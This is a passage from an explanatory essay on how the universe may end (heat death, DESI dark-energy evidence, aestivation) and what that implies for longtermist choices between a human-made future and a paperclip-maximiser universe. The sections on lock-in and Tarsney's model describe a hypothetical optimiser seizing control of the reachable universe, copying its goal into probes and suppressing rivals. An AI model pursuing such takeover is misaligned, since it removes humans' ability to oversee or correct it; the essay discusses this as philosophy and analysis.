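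Robin Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel found a mistake in the argument. Their *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) points out that it assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by heating the background radiation. The computer could instead move the entropy into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. Erasing one bit would then use up one bit of order, whatever the temperature of space. Suppose a tank holds *N* gas molecules, all confined to one half. Letting them spread through the whole tank raises their entropy by *N* bits, so an ideal machine could use the tank to erase *N* bits, whether now or a trillion years from now.

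Today's universe has plenty of places to put entropy other than cold space, so a civilisation doesn't have to sleep to compute efficiently. Bennett and colleagues accept that the original assumption about cold space may hold in the distant future, when the other places have run out.

Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that large black holes are already far colder than the background radiation, which also weakens the case for waiting. Their formula gives a temperature of about 6 × 10^−17 kelvin for a black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass. A machine that could send its heat into that black hole would erase about 4 × 10^16 times as many bits per joule as it could by heating the background, and it could start now. Waiting might still improve on that, but the claimed gain of 10^30 greatly overstates what a civilisation would lose by not waiting.

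### Whether dark energy is changing

The limit on how far machinery can reach and the lowest temperature both depend on dark energy staying constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, and *w* is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. Since 2024, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, have suggested that dark energy may be weakening.

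DESI maps galaxies to measure how fast space was expanding at different times in the past. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart, in today's distances, and the apparent size of this gap at each time serves as a ruler. Researchers combine these measurements with the background radiation and with Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance. The strength of the evidence depends on which data they combine. The first two figures below come from *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz, and the rest from *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), a paper on the Dark Energy Survey.

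| Data | Evidence that dark energy changes |
|---|---|
| DESI alone | 2.3 sigma |
| DESI and background radiation | 3.1 sigma |
| Both, with the Dark Energy Survey's original supernovae | 4.2 sigma |
| Both, with the same supernovae after recalibration | 3.2 sigma |
| Both, with the reanalysed Pantheon+ supernovae | 3.2 sigma |
| Both, with the reanalysed Union3.1 supernovae | 3.4 sigma |

If dark energy were constant and the researchers had accounted for all their errors, chance alone would produce a 4.2-sigma result about once in 37,000 tries and a 3.2-sigma result about once in 700. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma, or about once in 1.7 million tries, before claiming a discovery. Wang, Wang and Zhang tested five formulas for how dark energy might change and got results between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma (*Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, 2026).

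Researchers disagree about what the recalibration means. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) treats the closer agreement between supernova catalogues as strengthening the case against constant dark energy. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), a review, treats the evidence as an indication that depends on the dataset, and finds only a weak preference for changing dark energy after accounting for the more complicated model's extra freedom. The review's reading seems safer because all three catalogues are combined with the same DESI measurements, so their results are not independent confirmations.

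Cosmologists still disagree about whether dark energy is weakening. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as very convinced by the DESI result, and the cosmologist George Efstathiou as even more confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted it. According to El Cronista's *¿El universo al borde del colapso?*, a South Korean team that adjusted supernova measurements for the age of the supernovae's host galaxies thinks the acceleration of the universe's expansion may be declining. But Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the acceleration was continuing. DESI's full five-year analysis, with about three times as many galaxies and quasars, should appear in 2027.

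Even a firm discovery that dark energy has changed wouldn't tell us how the universe ends. The usual formula for the change is *w* = *w*₀ + *wₐ*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the size of the universe compared with today. With the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey data, *w*₀ is about −0.80 and *wₐ* about −0.72. When the universe was half its present size, *w* would have been about −1.16. If the formula held in the future, *w* would rise above −1/3, the point at which dark energy stops speeding up the expansion, once distances had grown by about 65%. But it would then keep rising forever, which makes no physical sense. The formula is a convenient summary of the past, and nobody knows what dark energy will do next.

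According to Ord, if *w* settled between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would keep accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies would be within reach, much as in the standard model. If it stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", which could come long before heat death. If it rose above −1/3 and stayed there, there would be no limit to how far a ship could go, and Dyson's scheme might work. Ord doubts that anyone would gain unlimited resources this way, because most matter may have decayed by the time travellers reached it, and other civilisations would claim their own share.

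The remaining possibility, which Schilling calls remote, is a "Big Crunch", in which the universe collapses. If space is flat, as measurements suggest, weaker dark energy alone would not cause this, because expansion would slow forever without reversing. Dark energy would have to start pulling space together, and the DESI results don't show that it will.

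## What the end of the universe implies for choosing between futures

If heat death comes, a human-made future and a paperclip universe will end in the same state, with nobody left to remember what came before. Some people conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter. Others think it matters more, because energy is limited or because a machine could keep pursuing its goal until the end.

### If everything ends the same way

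Bertrand Russell's *A Free Man's Worship* (1903) is the best-known statement of the gloomy view. Russell wrote that everything humans achieve will end "beneath the debris of a universe in ruins", and that people can safely build their lives only on "the firm foundation of unyielding despair". He still thought some things mattered, and near the end of the essay he urged people to ease one another's sorrows because the time in which they can help is short. He was more cheerful in a 1927 lecture, where he said that nobody really worries much about what will happen millions of years from now.

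Thomas Nagel answered the stronger claim in "The Absurd" (1971). People often say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. Longtermists, who think our effects on the far future should largely decide what we do now, would reject the idea that distant events don't matter today. But they would also reject the original claim, so they don't need Nagel's reply.

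Nagel also doubted that lasting longer would make our actions more worthwhile. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache needs no further purpose to justify it. If relieving the pain were not worthwhile in itself, it is hard to see how an effect a million years later could make it so.

A simple example shows what the argument from heat death has to assume. The numbers stand for total welfare in each period.

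| Future | Early | Middle | Late | After heat death | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made future | 50 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 160 |
| Paperclip universe without minds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universe full of suffering | −50 | −80 | −30 | 0 | −160 |

The three futures are equal only if we look at the "After heat death" column and ignore the rest. Judging them that way would also give us no reason to prevent the suffering in the bottom row. Hardly anyone judges a holiday or a friendship by how things are after it ends. *Is It Hubris to Think We Matter* (Fileva, 2023) ends with the thought that from some point on nothing will matter, possibly for eternity. Even if that is true, it applies only to the time after that point and doesn't change the 160.

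A machine could have a goal that depends only on the final state. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's utility function counts only the paperclips that exist at the very end. If it assigned zero probability to any surviving, every action would score zero and it would have no reason to make paperclips. If it assigned even a slight probability to some surviving, it would put all its effort into making that happen. A machine whose utility function counted every year of every paperclip's existence would still have a reason to make them in either case.

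Many people who accept all this still feel that the end of the universe makes human life trivial. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, explains the feeling by separating value from significance. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is equally bad whatever the size of the universe and however long humanity lasts. Kahane accepts that a thing's final value can in principle depend on its surroundings, as a pen may have more value because Lincoln used it, but he can't see why the size of the universe would reduce that value.

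How much attention something deserves, and so how significant it is, depends on what else is being considered. An accident that fills pages of a local newspaper might get a footnote in a history of the county and nothing in a history of England, because the larger histories have more important events to cover. An otherwise empty universe has no such events, so its vastness in space and time wouldn't make human life less significant, though it can seem to. Kahane thinks humans might be immensely significant on the cosmic scale, though we can't yet tell. If there is no life elsewhere, nearly everything of value in the universe could be on Earth.

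### What delay and waste would cost

Heat death also gives people a reason to hurry, because stars are using up energy that could support life. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many potential lives might be lost for each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster. He estimated that the supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars.

Bostrom assumed that advanced computers around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second. He also gave a more cautious figure for people who doubt that simulated minds are possible. If 10 billion biological humans could live around each star, the loss would still be more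 than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk that nobody ever uses these resources matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. The losses per second are huge only because the total is far larger. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people might speed up or slow down their settlement by years or decades. Suppose that the resources would last a billion years and people would use them at a steady rate. A delay of 10 million years would then lose 1% of the total, and an extra percentage point of risk that nobody ever uses them would reduce the expected total by the same amount. If survival is uncertain, the expected loss from the delay is smaller, because the delay matters only if people survive. Bostrom therefore said that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

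Ord's more recent figures suggest that delay loses even less. If the expansion of space puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, losing 1% of them takes about 50 million years. By that measure, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by more than about one in 5 billion.

Some people would reject this trade. Someone who wants only one galaxy loses very little either way. People who value welfare less the later it comes should care more about speed. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 1%, which is about as bad as an extra percentage point of risk.

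Bostrom made an exception for people who think our duties are mainly to those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, an early death for everyone alive is terrible, but the lives that never begin are not a loss. Speed would also matter if some people alive today could survive long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, since they would die of old age during a long delay. People who hold this view would have to weigh that risk against the risk of everyone dying early, much as Barnett does when he objects to long delays.

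The budget argument doesn't by itself favour the human-made future. A paperclip maximiser would start at once, waste little energy and use none for leisure. We can call the result a waste only if we think paperclips are a poor use of the energy. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from "failed (or flawed) expansion" rather than from delay. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers flawed expansion, because it includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth could achieve. Anyone who thinks a paperclip universe is nearly worthless should therefore accept a very long delay to avoid even a small chance of it.

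### Whether a mistake would last until the end

In his argument, Bostrom treats failure as permanent. An optimiser could make it permanent by copying its goal accurately into every probe and letting no rival grow strong enough to threaten it. It might then control most of the reachable universe for as long as there was energy to use, which people call lock-in. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, one participant thought the machine's goals would drift even if it tried to prevent this, because distance would force it to give its parts some independence and it would sometimes prioritise faster production over preventing drift.

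An optimiser would have to be very stable to rule until the last stars burn out, in 10^14 years. If its rule has the same probability *r* of ending each year, the chance that it lasts *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). For an even chance of lasting 10^14 years, *r* could be no higher than about one in 144 trillion. We have no evidence from human history about whether a machine could be that stable.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses the same formula to ask how long our present actions will make a difference. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. He counts this as one unit of value. The other is reducing the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, for instance by funding pandemic research. He treats the next thousand years as the near future and measures the second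 option's value after that period.

Leaving out a term for when people first leave for the stars, the expected value of the safety grant is

*p* × ∫ (*vₑ* + *vₛ* × *n*(*st*)) × *e*^(−*rt*) *dt*,

added up from *t* = 0 to the date when the universe can no longer support life. The terms are as follows:

- *p* is how much the grant raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.
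- *vₑ* is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, and *vₛ* is the value of a year of civilisation around another star.
- *n*(*st*) is the number of stars that settlers can reach in *t* years at speed *s*.
- *r* is the yearly rate of what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, which wipe out the difference the grant made.

A nullifying event can be bad or good. If the grant saves civilisation but a war destroys it 5,000 years later, the grant makes no difference after the war. If civilisation would have died out without the grant but another intelligent species would have replaced it, the grant makes no difference after the replacement. The factor *e*^(−*rt*) is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by year *t*.

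Tarsney chooses cautious numbers. He guesses that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. The $1 million pays for about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10^−14. He assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports an average of 300 million people. The table shows how the result depends on *r*.

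| Nullifying events per year | Value of the safety grant (public health = 1) | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 7,400 | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1 billion years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4 × 10^19 | 100 billion years |

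The value rises steeply as *r* falls because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. As long as most of the value comes from settling the Milky Way, making *r* ten times smaller can make the result about 10,000 times larger. The rise slows when settlers run out of stars there and have to cross the emptier space beyond, and it becomes as steep again only at much lower values of *r*. The bottom row is much too high because the model ignores the expansion of space, which would put most of the stars it counts out of reach. If people never leave the solar system, the safety grant does better only when *r* is below about one in 80 million.

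Heat death hardly affects any of these figures. Tarsney stops counting after 10^14 years, when the last stars burn out, but even in the bottom row of the table, 99% of the value arrives within the first 10^11 years. Stopping at any point after 100 million years would almost never change which grant is better. The date would matter only if *r* were far smaller than in the table, which he can't rule out. He tentatively suggests that people should plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

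Uncertainty about *r* makes the distant future count for more than an average rate would suggest. If *r* is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 10 million a year, the average is about one in 2,000. At that average rate, the chance of no nullifying event in 10,000 years would be about 0.7%. The true chance is about 50%, because such an event is very unlikely in that time if the lower rate is correct.

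For the same reason, the safety grant can have the higher expected value even if its supporters are probably wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. The grant is still worth at least 47 times as much as public health. But nearly all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million possibility, on top of the tiny chance that the grant makes any difference. Tarsney worries that it may be fanatical to base decisions on such small probabilities.

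His model weakens the simplest argument from lock-in. Suppose people prevent an optimiser from taking over this century, but another has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking over in every later year. Preventing the first takeover then gains only about 10,000 years of human control on average, even though the first optimiser might have ruled for a trillion years, because after the later takeover the universe would be much as it would have been anyway. For the gain to last, the human-made future has to be stable too.

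That is a strong reason to work on lasting safety as well as on surviving the first dangerous machine. But the easiest way to make a human-made future stable might be to fix its values early, and a mistake in them could then last as long as one in an optimiser's values. MacAskill's viatopia would therefore need firm protection against takeover while leaving people room to change their minds about what to build.

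### A memorial that nobody reads

One participant in the LessWrong discussion would keep a paperclip maximiser running after all life had died out because paperclips are a human invention. To the participant, the paperclips would be a sort of memorial to humans that might last until heat death. The participant admitted that this view might be confused, since it was an aesthetic preference about a universe they would never see.

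If protons decay, a memorial made of paperclips will disappear long before the last black holes do. It would also be a poor record, because a galaxy full of identical paperclips contains hardly more information about humanity than one paperclip. To make them, the machine would take apart the libraries, museums and cities from which a visitor could have learned much more.

People who want to leave a lasting trace can do so without an optimiser. Tarsney mentions burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it could easily remain for a million years, though he uses the example to show that a change can last a very long time and still be unimportant. NASA's two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, carry gold-plated records of sounds and pictures from Earth and are already leaving the solar system.

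Whether an unread trace has any value depends partly on whether things can be good when nobody experiences them. Moore thought they could. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone could ever see, and argued that it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. This would be a reason to keep an unseen cathedral, but it's less clearly a reason to keep unseen paperclips, especially if the machine had turned mountains and rings of ice into wire. Another participant in the discussion suggested asking how much you would value something you want if it existed outside the universe, or too far away for anything to ever return from it. If a memorial were spread across many galaxies, most of it would eventually be that far from anyone in a single group of them.

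A memorial might instead matter because people alive now want to be remembered, but they usually want other people to know about them, and no number of paperclips can achieve that. Those who only want it to be true that they lived don't need a memorial, because once someone has lived and been happy, that remains a fact even if every trace of it has gone. Russell wrote that the good and evil in people's lives become eternal through "the immortality of the past".

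### If the future has no end

If dark energy weakens enough, or physicists have missed something, life might be able to go on forever. We could then no longer assume that all futures end the same way, but adding up welfare would also stop working as a way to compare them. Suppose one future contains one unit of welfare in every century and another contains two. Both sums are infinite, so a total utilitarian can't say that the second is better. Multiplying by probabilities doesn't help, because a 1% chance of an infinite sum has the same expected value as a 99% chance.

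Bostrom set this problem aside in *Astronomical Waste*, though he noted that it might force utilitarians to give less weight to later welfare. Tarsney avoids it by assuming an end date, but points out that any *r* above zero would keep the total finite even without one. The problem could arise even if life in our part of the universe must end. If space is infinite and contains infinitely many happy beings, the total is already infinite, and neither humans nor optimisers could raise it.

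Philosophers and economists have proposed other rules. One, the overtaking rule, compares running totals. If one future's total moves ahead and stays ahead, that future is better. A future that gains two units a century is therefore better than one that gains one unit. The rule gives no answer if the two futures keep overtaking each other forever.

The ranking also depends on the order in which we count. Suppose that in one future two good centuries follow every empty one, and in another two empty centuries follow every good one. Counting through time, the first soon moves ahead and stays ahead. Yet each has infinitely many good centuries and infinitely many empty ones, so rearranging the centuries of one would produce the other. Centuries have a natural order in time, but people scattered through infinite space have none, and counting them in a different order could reverse the ranking.

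We could also compare the average welfare per century over the very long run. This also ranks two units above one, but it ignores any temporary loss. A future that began with a million years of torture would tie with one that didn't, if they were the same afterwards. Discounting later welfare makes the sums finite again, but only by treating people as less important because they live later.

Under all these rules, an endless human-made future with good lives in every century is better than an endless universe of paperclips with no minds in it. The rules differ on closer comparisons and on delay. Suppose people can start now with a 90% chance of lasting forever, or wait *d* years and have a 91% chance, and that each year of civilisation counts as one unit. After *t* years, the expected totals are 0.90*t* and 0.91(*t* − *d*). The second is larger whenever *t* exceeds 91*d*, so under the overtaking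 rule one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of any finite length. The longest justified delay is a little over 10 million years in Bostrom's argument for a finite future, and about 13 months with a discount of 1% a year.
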